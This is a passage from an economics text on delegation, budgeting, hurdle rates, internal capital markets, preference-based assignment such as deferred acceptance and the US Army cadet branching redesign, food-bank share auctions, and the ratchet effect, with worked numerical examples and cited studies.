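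Headquarters therefore builds either 0.15 or 0.65. If the right size is 0.29, the manager wants 0.39. She would like to exaggerate a little, but she reports truthfully because 0.15 is slightly closer to 0.39 than 0.65 is. Within a range of length L the expected loss is L²/12, so the overall expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A third message would not work, because each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Even if the shortest range had length 0, the three would add up to 1.2, which is more than 1. Another equilibrium always exists, in which the manager says nothing informative and headquarters ignores her.

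If headquarters delegates the decision fully, the plant is always 0.1 too large and the loss is always 0.01.

The remaining arrangement is to delegate up to a cap, c. The manager builds what she wants if that is no more than c, and otherwise builds c. The expected loss is

0.01 × (c − 0.1) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − 0.1 to 1.

The integral equals [0.001 + (1 − c)³]/3, so the derivative of the whole expression is 0.01 − (1 − c)². This is zero at c = 0.9, where the loss is 0.0087. The cap then binds whenever the right size is above 0.8, and the average right size in those cases is also 0.9. This illustrates the general condition given by Ball and Gao (2023) in *Benefiting from Bias*, that the best cap is the size headquarters would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. A minimum size would be pointless, since the manager never wants too small a plant.

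The cap works much better than cheap talk only because headquarters keeps its promise not to interfere. When the manager builds 0.5, headquarters can work out that the right size is 0.4. If it then reduced the plant to 0.4, she would expect the same next time and inflate her choice, and they would be back to cheap talk.

### How the ranking changes as the bias grows

The same calculations for other biases give the following expected losses.

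| Manager's bias | Decide without asking | Ask, then decide | Delegate fully | Delegate up to the best cap | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the manager's advice is useless, because the "small" range has shrunk to nothing. Full delegation still beats deciding without asking until the bias reaches about 0.29. So whenever the advice is useful here, headquarters does better to hand over the decision than to ask and then decide. With the best cap, the manager keeps some discretion until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point she always builds up to the cap, which is the size headquarters would have chosen without her.

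In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared communication with delegation more generally and found that headquarters should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to its own uncertainty. For example, if headquarters already knew that the right size was between 0.4 and 0.6, it would lose only 0.0033 by building 0.5 without asking, so even a bias of 0.1 would be too large to justify full delegation.

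Dessein also found that headquarters should sometimes give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.3, and a regional director with a bias of 0.15 listens to her and then decides. The manager tells the director more than she would tell headquarters, because their aims are closer. The director builds either 0.25 or 0.75, and headquarters loses 0.066, less than if it decided itself or delegated to the manager without a cap. But keeping a veto over the manager's choice usually makes headquarters worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

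### When a cap is the best limit

Headquarters could restrict the manager in other ways, such as giving her a list of three permitted sizes. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that when payments cannot depend on what she says, designing a contract means choosing which decisions to permit. Without lotteries, a direct mechanism assigns one decision to each report, so by choosing a report, the manager chooses from a list of decisions. For example, a cap of 0.9 is equivalent to promising to build 0.1 more than the size she reports, up to 0.9. Gan, Hu and Weng (2022), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, extend this to two divisions whose decisions need to fit together. Each division's limits then depend on what the other reports, and both get less discretion when coordination matters more.

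Ball and Gao trace the research on when it is best to permit an unbroken range of decisions. In 1977 Holmström proved that a range is best in the case worked through above, with a uniform distribution, squared losses and a constant bias. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano let the bias vary with the right decision. They found that a range is still best unless the bias varies sharply, in which case the principal should permit just two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek later found the exact condition for a range to be best with squared losses, which is met when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

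Whether a cap is best also depends on the distribution of the right size. With a constant bias of 0.1, a cap is best if the probability density never falls by more than about 63% over a stretch of 0.1. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example that breaks this condition, in which the right size is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chance. If headquarters permits only those two sizes, the manager always builds the right one. When the right size is 0.4, she wants 0.5, but she builds 0.4 because 0.9 is much too large for her. Under the best cap, 0.9, she would build 0.5 when the right size is 0.4, and the average loss across the two cases would be 0.005.

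Jia finds that a headquarters that knows only the average right size does best by drawing the cap at random and telling the manager the result before she chooses. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that headquarters knows nothing about the probabilities and wants to limit its worst possible loss. The best rule in that case always permits one low default size, always forbids the sizes just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range with randomly drawn limits. The gap stops a manager who wants only slightly more than the default from taking that extra amount.

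Whether the lottery is worth using depends on the manager's bias. By their formula, it reduces the worst loss by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17, when the bias is 0.5. When the bias is 0.1, an ordinary cap of 0.9 already limits the loss to 0.01, and the lottery improves on that by only about a hundredth of 1%. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that even when headquarters is unsure how biased the manager is, it should set one cap for everyone rather than offer a choice of terms, if large errors hurt it enough.

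### Managers who must first find out, and budgets for several projects

The manager may have to do some work to learn the right size. If she learns nothing, she wants 0.6, the average plus her bias. Ball and Gao show that headquarters may do best to forbid sizes near 0.6, so that she does worse if she stays uninformed.

Suppose headquarters keeps the 0.9 cap and also forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.8. Learning the right size is now worth 0.115 to the manager, up from 0.081. Headquarters' loss when she is informed rises from 0.009 to 0.014. Its loss when she is uninformed does not change, because she can choose 0.4 instead of 0.6, and both are equally far from the average. Headquarters therefore gains from the gap if it raises her chance of learning the right size from, say, 50% to 54%. An uninformed manager with no bias would have chosen 0.5, and forbidding that would have increased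 headquarters' loss too. This is why headquarters sometimes prefers a manager with a small bias to one with none, depending on how hard the information is to get.

Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, proposes a different incentive. Headquarters approves a project only if the manager goes through a burdensome process of presentations and financial analyses. If good projects benefit her more than bad ones, she will go through the process only for those that seem good enough, and she will want to find out which they are before she starts. The process produces nothing directly, and if headquarters makes it too burdensome, she will give up on some profitable projects.

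When one manager runs several projects, a shared limit can leave her discretion that separate limits would remove. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers two decisions where the manager has a large bias in both. Suppose she runs two plants and wants each to be 0.5 larger than headquarters does. Separate caps would fix both at 0.5, for a loss of 0.083 each. If headquarters instead sets a total of 1 and lets her divide it, she has no reason to distort the split, because her bias is the same for both plants. The loss falls to 0.042 per plant.

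### Why hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

Many companies set their hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from a project, above their cost of capital, so they turn down projects that look profitable. In 1985 Antle and Eppen explained this as a way to limit slack.

Suppose a project will return 132 in a year and capital costs 10%, so the return is worth 120 today. The project's cost is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120. Only the manager knows it, and she keeps as slack whatever she does not need. If headquarters will fund any request up to B, she always asks for B, provided that it covers her cost. Headquarters then nets 120 − B whenever the cost is below B, or on average

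(120 − B) × (B − 80)/40.

If headquarters funded every worthwhile project, B would be 120 and all the gain would go into slack. The best limit is 100, which nets 10 on average. A project that costs 100 returns 132, so the limit amounts to a hurdle rate of 32%, more than three times the cost of capital. Headquarters turns down a project that costs 110, although it would earn 20%. As with the high-cost division's small order, headquarters gives up some profitable business to keep more of the gain from the rest.

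Like the lottery over project approvals, the hurdle works only if the manager believes that headquarters will not relent.

### Spending accounts and audits

In practice, headquarters can often check a manager's claim at some cost. Malenko summarises a 1996 model by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, in which headquarters gives the manager an initial spending limit. The manager can ask for more, but then risks an audit. In 1998, Harris and Raviv found that with two projects, a single limit should cover both.

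Malenko (2011), in *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, extended the problem over time. Projects arrive at random, and only the manager sees them arrive or knows how good they are. She gets a private benefit from every dollar she invests. Headquarters can pay for an audit that reveals a project's true quality. Under the paper's assumptions, the best of all possible procedures has two parts:

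1. The manager gets a spending account, which grows over time, and pays for small projects from it as she sees fit.
2. She passes any project that deserves more than a set amount to headquarters, which audits it. If the audit supports her, headquarters pays the full cost and her account is untouched. If not, headquarters penalises her.

The account discourages waste because money spent now is unavailable later. If she overspends on one project, she loses as much private benefit on later ones as she gains, so she may as well spend the money where it earns the firm most. But the account also distorts investment. After a busy period the balance is low and she turns down good projects, and after a quiet one it is high and she accepts poor ones. A large project would drain the account and make this distortion much worse, so the firm does better to audit projects above a certain size.

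The threshold depends on what an audit costs. If audits are free, headquarters should check everything. Malenko mentions an Indian textile plant where the manager needed approval for even minor spending from a superior who lived next door. If audits are prohibitively expensive, the manager should have an account and no threshold. If headquarters has two kinds of audit, one cheap and one thorough, it should set two thresholds, much as large manufacturers send bigger projects to an investment committee and the biggest to the chief executive.

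The result depends on the strong assumptions that the manager enjoys every dollar of investment equally, whatever the project, and that her pay does not depend on performance. If she likes some kinds of project more than others, headquarters may need separate accounts, such as one for research and one for equipment. The model does not justify the common rule that a division loses any budget it has not spent by the end of the year, though Malenko suggests that the rule may make sense when headquarters does not know how much the manager enjoys spending.

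### What finance chiefs report

In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) asked chief financial officers how their companies handle these problems. They wrote to 992 diversified companies in Western Europe in 2010, and 115 replied, more than half of them in German-speaking countries.

The arrangements that companies describe in their replies are much like Malenko's. About 97% of the companies require headquarters' approval for projects above a certain size, with a median threshold of €500,000. On average, divisions can make 39% of capital spending without explicit approval. That share is 32% in companies that report serious conflicts between headquarters and divisions and 44% in the others, which fits the prediction that a larger bias should mean less discretion. It is 46% in large companies and 29% in small ones.

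About 71% of the finance chiefs agreed that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, 56% that these managers prefer to run larger divisions, and 51% said that the forecasts in proposals turn out too high. The survey also asked how important various practices were for getting truthful forecasts, and told respondents not to count a practice they used for other reasons.

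| Practice | Rated very or highly important |
|---|---|
| Tying division managers' pay to the whole firm's results | 73% |
| Requiring information that headquarters can verify | 69% |
| Setting hurdle rates above the true cost of capital | 53% |
| Auditing investments afterwards | 44% |
| Guaranteeing each division a minimum budget | 33% |
| Making more of a manager's pay depend on performance if she claims better prospects | 17% |

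The practice at the bottom is the closest to a menu of contracts. The most popular one is a form of profit sharing, so many of these companies do not fit the pure case in which pay cannot respond at all. Support for high hurdle rates fits Antle and Eppen's explanation. However, *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* also reports that only 44% of companies with serious internal conflicts rated high hurdle rates as important, compared with 62% of the others, which points the other way. The difference is only weakly significant, and high hurdles may reduce the conflicts that finance chiefs notice. A single anonymous survey cannot separate these explanations or show whether the companies do what their finance chiefs say.

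### A budget as a substitute for commitment

If headquarters can keep its promises and managers care only about money, approving each cost report up to a limit has the same effect as handing the manager a budget of that amount. Holmström suggested that handing over authority may still be the more convincing promise. In an experiment at the University of Göttingen, 160 students played headquarters or a division manager for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. The project earned 200 points and cost between 0 and 200, and only the manager knew the cost.

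In half of the sessions headquarters had to stick to its limit, and in the other half it could approve more. The researchers also varied whether headquarters announced a limit and then ruled on a cost report, or gave the manager a budget to spend. If the limit was not binding, a manager with a budget could ask for more. Headquarters' average earnings per round were as follows.

| | Headquarters rules on a report | Manager holds a budget |
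|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | 42.0 | 39.3 |
| Limit that headquarters can raise | 32.8 | 37.1 |

In standard theory, headquarters should set a binding limit at 100, which would get it 50, and it would get almost nothing if its limit were not binding. Headquarters actually set binding limits of over 120, and did far better than predicted when its limits were not binding.

With binding limits, the small gap between the two arrangements could easily be due to chance. When headquarters could give way, managers who held a budget asked for less, an average of 156 points compared with 161 in the cost reports. Headquarters approved about 86% of over-limit requests under both arrangements, but the approved requests were smaller when the manager already had a budget. The difference in requests is statistically significant, but headquarters' gain of about four points is only marginally so. Partners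 never met twice, so headquarters could not build a reputation for refusing, which is another way for a real firm to make its limits credible.

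## Assigning people and goods by stated preferences, without payments

Caps and budgets limit what one manager can do, but they do not help decide who gets a job that several people want. An organisation with many posts to fill usually cannot auction them the way headquarters auctioned the machine to its divisions, but it can ask people to rank the posts and then apply a rule to the rankings. If people can lose a place by ranking honestly, they will rank strategically, and the organisation will fill its posts using false information.

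### Two procedures on one example

Suppose a firm has three engineers to place in three offices. Each engineer ranks the offices, and each office's manager ranks the engineers.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
| Ben | Paris | Oslo | Rome |
| Cleo | Rome | Oslo | Paris |
| Paris manager | Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| Rome manager | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| Oslo manager | Ben | Cleo | Ana |

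Under immediate acceptance, everyone applies to their first choice, and each manager permanently accepts the best applicant. Anyone not accepted applies to their second choice if it is still open, and so on. Ana and Ben apply to Paris, where the manager takes Ben, and Cleo gets Rome. That was Ana's second choice, so she gets Oslo, her last. If she had put Rome first, the manager there would have taken her instead of Cleo. Boston assigned pupils to schools this way until 2005.

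David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the alternative, deferred acceptance, in 1962. Managers' acceptances are now provisional until the end.

1. Ana and Ben apply to Paris, and Cleo applies to Rome. The Paris manager holds on to Ben and turns Ana away.
2. Ana applies to Rome. The manager there prefers her to Cleo and lets Cleo go.
3. Cleo applies to Oslo, which is empty. Nobody is left without a place, so all three placements become final.

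Ana gets Rome without lying. Trying Paris first cost her nothing, because the Rome manager was still free to drop Cleo.

This result is also stable, meaning that no engineer and manager would both prefer each other to their assigned match. Immediate acceptance sent Ana to Oslo, although she and the Rome manager would both have preferred her to go to Rome. Deferred acceptance rules this out. If Ana prefers another office to her own, she has already applied there, and the manager turned her away for an engineer they preferred. The manager may later have replaced that engineer, but only with one they preferred even more.

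### Why applicants can afford to be honest

If Ana's honest list gets her a post she likes less than Rome, no false list can get her Rome. The argument for this is short and works for any number of people and posts.

1. Take the match in which the false list gets her Rome. It is stable, given the lists that everyone submitted. It would still be stable if she had listed Rome and nothing else, since she would have the only post she asked for.
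2. Now take her honest list and cross out everything below Rome. The procedure runs as before until the Rome manager turns her away, and she then has nowhere left to apply. The match that leaves her without a post would also be stable if she had listed only Rome, because the manager there has someone he prefers.
3. With Rome as her only entry, there would therefore be one stable match in which she has a post and another in which she has none. But a standard theorem says that, for any given set of rankings, the same people have posts in every stable match.

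Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for the engineers, but not for the managers. The Oslo manager ends up with Cleo but would rather have Ben. If he declares Cleo unsuitable, she applies to Paris, where the manager prefers her to Ben, so Ben then applies to Oslo. The Oslo manager gets his favourite by lying, but Ben and Cleo are worse off.

If the managers made the offers, employees could gain by misreporting their preferences. Each manager would get their first choice, so Cleo would go to Paris, her last choice. But if she refused Paris, the manager there would turn to Ben, Ben would give up Oslo, and the Oslo manager would turn to Cleo. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure can guarantee a stable match and also make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides.

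An organisation can avoid this difficulty by ranking the applicants itself. If every office must use the same merit list, deferred acceptance gives the same result as letting people choose in order of merit.

### How the US Army assigned its cadets

Every year the US Army assigns thousands of graduating cadets to branches such as infantry, aviation and cyber. For decades it ranked cadets by merit, combining academic, physical and military performance, then went down the list and gave each cadet their favourite branch that still had places. *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) describes what happened when the Army wanted the assignment to serve other aims too.

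The first new aim was to keep young officers for longer. Cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, normally owe five years of service. From 2006, a cadet who volunteered to serve three more years in a particular branch got priority over all non-volunteers for 25% of its posts. Merit order still decided the other 75% (*Minimalist Market Design*, 2024).

Cadets ranked the branches and separately marked those where they would serve longer. Suppose a branch has eight posts, six filled by merit and two with priority for cadets who volunteer to serve longer. The seventh-best applicant volunteers, but the eighth and everyone below do not. Both get in, but the seventh owes eight years and the eighth owes five. The seventh could have had the same post for five years by hiding her willingness to serve longer. The form also didn't let a cadet report that she would accept eight years in aviation to avoid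 the infantry, but would rather spend five years in the engineers.

In 2013 Sönmez and a colleague proposed a rule that would fix both faults. The Army thought the rule was too complicated for problems that seemed small. In *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021) count an average of 22 cadets in each class of about 960 who took on extra years of service needlessly, across the classes of 2014 to 2019. The Army could correct such cases by hand.

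The problems grew when the Army also tried to match cadets' talents to branches. For the class of 2020, each branch sorted cadets into high, medium and low tiers, and merit order applied only within a tier. Volunteering for extra years of service now moved a cadet to the top of her tier for every post in the branch, not just a quarter of them. The Army then imposed the extra years on the lowest-priority volunteers first, stopping once a quarter of the branch's posts carried them. If 50 of a branch's 100 new officers had volunteered, only the bottom 25 would serve longer, while the other 25 would have gained priority without serving extra years.

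Whether a cadet should volunteer therefore depended on what others did. Military intelligence had 58 posts and 92 volunteers, so a strong candidate could volunteer and hope that weaker ones would have to serve the three extra years. In engineering, a strong candidate who volunteered risked serving those years for a post she would have got anyway. Greenberg and colleagues give an example with eight cadets and six posts in which changing the lowest-ranked cadet's preferences reverses the best choice for four cadets above her.

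### The evidence of strategic ranking

West Point's leaders saw the danger and held a trial run. They showed cadets the results and gave them six days to revise their choices. Sönmez (2025), in slides also titled *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process*, compares the two rounds.

| | Classes of 2014–19, yearly average | Class of 2020, trial run | Class of 2020, final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets who took on extra years needlessly | 22 | 112 | 85 |
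| Cadets who owed no extra years but needed to volunteer to get the post | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| Cadets involved in priority reversals | 20 | 178 | 75 |

In a priority reversal, one cadet gets a place in a branch on standard terms, while another with higher priority for that branch has to serve longer in it or gets a branch she ranked lower. In 2020 the Army could no longer correct all of these reversals by hand, because some changed which branch a cadet entered.

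The drop between the two rounds suggests that cadets changed their answers to suit the rule, though they might instead have learned more about the branches during those weeks. The next class also submitted two rounds of rankings, but under a rule that rewarded honesty. When Greenberg and colleagues ran those rankings through the 2020 rule, the results of the two rounds differed little, which makes learning a less likely explanation. The 18 cadets in the middle row are weaker evidence, since some may have been willing to serve the extra years.

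In a survey, one cadet complained that "we cannot choose what we want and have to play games". Only 38.8% of respondents picked the correct description of the rule, while 43.3% wrongly believed that volunteers served longer only if they could not have got the post without volunteering.

### What replaced the old rules

Starting with the class of 2021, cadets ranked combinations of branch and length of service. A list might begin with aviation for five years, then engineering for five, then aviation for eight. The new procedure extends deferred acceptance to these combinations.

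1. A cadet offers to serve on the terms at the top of her list.
2. The branch provisionally fills its ordinary posts with the highest-priority cadets who have offered standard terms. It fills its remaining posts from the other offers, giving volunteers whatever advantage the Army's policy allows.
3. A cadet whose offer fails makes the next one on her list, which may be for the same branch with a longer commitment.

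In the eight-post example, the seventh cadet would first offer five years and get the post. She would offer eight only if five were not enough, so she could no longer take on extra years unnecessarily.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that only one direct mechanism meets five conditions. No cadet gets a place she likes less than having none. No place stays empty if an unassigned cadet would take it on standard terms. No cadet prefers the place of someone with lower priority at that branch. Extra years count exactly as much as they should under the Army's policy. Finally, reporting preferences truthfully is a dominant strategy.

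Of the cadets surveyed, 50% preferred the longer form and 21% preferred the old one, although the Army had worried that the longer form would confuse people. Of the 994 cadets in the class of 2021, 36 ranked at least one other option between their favourite branch on standard terms and the same branch with extra years of service, which the old form did not allow. The Army then adopted the mechanism for more than 3,000 cadets in its university training programme.

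Honest rankings also helped the Army set its policy. The Army raised the share of posts where volunteers had an advantage from 25% to 35%, and let volunteers in the high and medium tiers move ahead of everyone who had not volunteered. Given the class of 2021's rankings, 44 cadets would have received a longer commitment under the old settings, and 68 did under the new ones. These figures do not show whether the officers performed better, or how many would have stayed eight years anyway.

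### Internal job markets

After their first assignment, Army officers change jobs about every three years. Officers rank jobs and units rank officers, so both sides can misreport. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) reports a randomised trial in 115 separate markets, each for one rank and occupation, such as infantry captains. Some markets used deferred acceptance, with officers as the applicants. In the others, career managers made the assignments using both sides' rankings and their own judgement.

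Deferred acceptance reduced the share of officers who left the Army in their first year by 1.1 percentage points, or about a sixth, though this result depends on the correction used for testing several outcomes at once. By the end of the second year, the difference was only 0.3 points and could easily have been due to chance. Performance ratings and promotions did not improve. In the markets run by career managers, 24% of officers said they always submitted their true preferences, and deferred acceptance raised that share by only 2.4 points.

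Private deals may explain much of this. In about 45% of matches in both kinds of market, the officer had ranked the job first and the unit had ranked the officer first for it. Davis and colleagues looked at units that had advertised several almost identical jobs. When an officer and a unit ranked each other first, they chose the same vacancy far more often than chance would predict. This suggests that they had agreed on it beforehand, because officers and units that simply liked each other would often have chosen different vacancies.

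The proof that applicants lose nothing by ranking jobs honestly assumes that the managers' rankings are fixed. If a manager will rank an officer first only if she promises to rank the job first, she may lose the job by ranking honestly. Mutual first choices are also easy to spot without a computer, so career managers may have made many of the same matches as the algorithm.

The trial measured match quality indirectly, through retention and performance, and relied on officers' own reports of whether they had ranked honestly. The career managers also saw the rankings, so the trial does not show what would happen if an organisation ignored its staff's preferences altogether.

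Following those preferences may produce matches that the firm considers less valuable. *Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared the matches that another large organisation would dictate with those from deferred acceptance. By the firm's measure of quality, its matches were 33% more valuable than random ones within the same job categories, while those from deferred acceptance were only 5% more valuable. But workers ranked the deferred-acceptance matches about 38 percentiles higher on average. The firm's matches used skills that workers already had, while the workers' choices helped them learn new ones. These figures do not settle which method earns the firm more, since people may quit or slack off in jobs they dislike.

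### Food banks that bid with artificial money

A ranking shows that someone prefers one thing to another, but not by how much. This matters more when an organisation gives out many different goods every day. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks across the United States, used to offer each load to the food bank at the head of a queue. In 2005 it gave the food banks an artificial currency, called shares, to bid for loads.

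Food banks that serve more people in need receive more shares. Auctions take place twice a day, and the highest bidder for each load spends the shares it bid. The charity then returns the spent shares to the food banks, again according to need. Shares can only buy donated food, so a food bank that overbids today will get less later. Malenko's spending account discourages waste in the same way.

Suppose two food banks have 100 shares each, and both prefer cereal to potatoes. The first already gets plenty of potatoes from local farms, so it bids 90 for a load of cereal and nothing for potatoes. The second bids 60 for the cereal and 5 for the potatoes. It gets the potatoes and keeps 95 shares for later loads. The bids showed a difference in need that the food banks' identical rankings would have missed. But the bids are not fully honest, because a winner gives up the shares it bid.

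Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, estimated in 2022 that it had raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, by changing where it went. Small food banks got 72% more food per client than large ones, by weight, with little loss of nutrition. The whole network switched together, so there was no comparison group. The change introduced prices and a free choice of loads at the same time, so letting food banks take turns choosing from a list might have achieved part of the gain. The estimate also does not measure how the change affected the health of the people who ate the food.

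### Choosing among rankings, currency and discretion

Deferred acceptance based on people's rankings is a strong option when each person needs one post. Staff don't need to guess what others will do, and the organisation learns what they want. The Army's experience suggests that the ranking form must cover everything people care about, including the terms of the job. It also helps to fix the priorities before anyone submits a ranking, as the Army did with its branch ratings. Much of the advantage may disappear if managers can still bargain with applicants over rankings, as in the officers' market.

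An artificial currency works better for people who take part often and want different things. Their bids reflect how strong their preferences are, and they can give up a good load today for a better one next week. The currency is poorly suited to career moves, because an employee choosing her last posting before retirement would spend her whole balance on it, however slight her preference, and someone who moves every three years gets little practice at bidding.

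The case for managers' discretion is that rankings leave out some of what the organisation needs. If Ana speaks Norwegian, she may be worth far more to the firm in Oslo, but neither she nor the Rome manager has any reason to consider that. But a manager who can send her there can also do favours for friends, and staff who know he will read their rankings may distort them to influence him.

The organisation can instead build some of its own needs into the priorities, as the Army did by letting branches rate cadets. It then has to decide openly how much those needs should count. The branches would not let low-rated cadets move ahead of everyone else by volunteering for extra years. With the class of 2021's rankings, this restriction meant that 68 cadets took on extra years instead of 89.

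## Keeping truth-telling worthwhile over time and up the hierarchy

A West Point cadet ranks the branches once, but a division that reports its cost will usually deal with the same headquarters again the next year. If headquarters responds to a low reported cost by setting tougher terms, the division has a reason to hide its low cost from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets rise after a good year but rarely fall after a bad one.

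### The component example over two years

The division in the earlier example makes a component at a unit cost of either $2,000 or $4,000. The best one-year menu offers it a total of $24,000 for 8 units or $16,000 for 4 units. In this version, the two sides deal with each other for two years, the cost stays the same, and money next year counts as much as money now. Headquarters can promise this year's terms but not next year's.

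A low-cost division that chooses to make 8 units for 24 earns 8. Its choice reveals its cost, so next year headquarters offers only 16 for 8 units and the division earns nothing. If it poses as high-cost, it earns 8 this year from the smaller order. Next year headquarters offers 24 for 6 units, which the division can make for 12, so posing earns it 20 over the two years instead of 8.

To make honesty worthwhile, headquarters would have to pay that 20 at once, which raises the price of the 8 units to 36. But a high-cost division can make 8 units for 32, so it would take the 36, keep the extra 4 and refuse next year's offer. *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) calls this a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy.

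Headquarters can still separate the two types by moving the orders further apart. In the earlier notation, honesty now requires

- low cost: t_L − 2q_L ≥ t_H − 2q_H + 12
- high cost: t_H − 4q_H ≥ t_L − 4q_L

Adding the two gives q_L − q_H ≥ 6, while the orders in the one-year menu differ by only 4. The best menu that meets this condition offers 9 units for 36 or 3 units for 12. It nets 13.5 on average in the first year and 25 in the second, when headquarters knows the cost. Headquarters could instead offer everyone 6 units for 24 in the first year, which nets 18 but leaves it knowing nothing more about the cost. The usual menu then nets 20 in the second year.

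A longer relationship makes it harder to separate low-cost divisions from high-cost ones. With four more years to come instead of one, a low-cost division would gain 48 later by posing as a high-cost one, so the orders for the two types would have to differ by 24 units. Headquarters would then have to order at least 24 units from a low-cost division, even though an order that large has negative value to headquarters.

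### What survives of truthful reporting

In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole studied a planner who pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit and revises both after a year. An efficient firm can hide its efficiency by producing as little as an inefficient one, which brings a loss now but easier terms next year. If the loss is larger than the gain from easier terms, the firm reveals its efficiency. If the gain is larger, but not much larger, it hides some of the time, and if the gain is much larger, it always hides.

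A higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, so the planner may offer a higher bonus in the first year than it would in a single-year relationship. In one version of the example, the efficient firm produces twice as much as the weaker firm at any given bonus, and each unit is worth 10 to the planner after allowing for the cost of raising money. The efficient firm would gain 50 next year from being mistaken for the weaker one. Hiding costs it a quarter of the square of the bonus, so a bonus of about 14 is needed to prevent hiding. If the efficient firm were only 10% more productive, the bonus would have to be about 33, because a firm loses little by imitating a similar one. The planner may even do best to offer first-year terms that the weaker firm refuses, although it would want both firms to produce in a single-year relationship. In the component example, that policy would net only 35 over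 the two years.

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985, published 1988), Laffont and Tirole showed that when a contractor's baseline cost can take any value in a range, no first-year scheme can get every type of contractor to reveal its cost.

The earlier contractor, who needs e²/20 thousand dollars in compensation for cutting costs by e thousand, illustrates their reasoning. Under a fixed price he cuts costs by 10 thousand. If he cuts them by $100 less, he loses about 50 cents this year. But the buyer then overestimates his baseline by $100, which is worth almost $100 to him next year. To stop every type of contractor from doing this, the buyer would have to reward low costs so generously that slightly worse contractors would imitate better ones for a year and then quit.

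When the range of baselines is narrow, a buyer who wants a reasonably simple scheme does best to set nearly everyone the same cost target. The most efficient contractors then make little effort in the first year, while the least efficient work harder than they would if the buyer knew their costs. With quadratic effort costs and equally likely baselines, the average marginal cost of effort is the same as in a one-year contract. The ratchet effect therefore need not reduce effort overall, but it distributes it inefficiently among contractors.

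With imperfect commitment, the revelation principle holds in a weaker form. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that a principal dealing with one agent can still ask for the agent's type, and that honesty can be one of the agent's best choices, though the agent may not choose it every time. Suppose a low-cost division tells the truth half the time. One in three claims of a high cost is false, so next year headquarters orders 5 units from a high-cost division instead of 6. The lie is worth 10 next year instead of 12, so headquarters can pay less to induce honesty, but it also learns less.

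Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore full honesty by putting a confidential device between the two sides. For example, the division could tell a clerk its true cost, and if the cost is low, the clerk would toss a coin to decide whether to tell headquarters "low" or "high". The designer chooses how much headquarters learns as well as what it orders. Unlike Bester and Strausz's result, theirs also covers relationships with no fixed end. Bester and Strausz's result can fail with several agents, but Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, find that it still holds if payments are possible and at most one agent has private information.

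### Renegotiation

A binding two-year contract only partly solves the problem, because both sides can still agree to change it. Suppose headquarters commits to the one-year menu for both years, and a division picks 4 units for 16 each year. In the second year headquarters will be tempted, as before, to order two more units for slightly over 8. The division would agree, and a court would have no reason to stop them. But a low-cost division that expects this change can pose as high-cost and earn 20 over the two years, compared with 16 if it reports honestly.

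Headquarters can respond by promising a low-cost division 8 units for 26 in both years. This also earns the division 20 in total, and it will never agree to give up the second payment. A high-cost division would lose 6 a year on the same contract, so it could not profit by accepting the contract for the first year and then leaving.

| Arrangement | First-year profit | Second-year profit | Total |
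|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters keeps to the one-year menu | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Two-year contract that both sides may agree to change | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Yearly contracts that separate the types at once | 13.5 | 25 | 38.5 |
| Yearly contracts, with one offer for everyone at first | 18 | 20 | 38 |

Headquarters would be better off if it could rule out even changes that both sides want. Laffont and Tirole likewise find that a principal that can commit fully should repeat the one-period scheme and ignore what it has learned.

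Sometimes the parties have good reason to leave room for changes. *Contracting with Escape Clauses* (2023) studies a principal that can offer fewer contracts than there are types of agent, so some agents get terms that suit them badly. Letting an agent cancel in specified circumstances and wait for a new offer improves the fit but creates some inefficiency over time.

### Evidence of holding back

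Factory workers understood the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. Donald Roy, the sociologist whose machine-shop records Jensen used, worked in the shop in 1944 and 1945. He reported that machinists kept their piecework earnings to about $1.25 an hour on easy jobs because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. Laffont and Tirole quote a 1978 textbook that describes the same fear as a tradition among workers.

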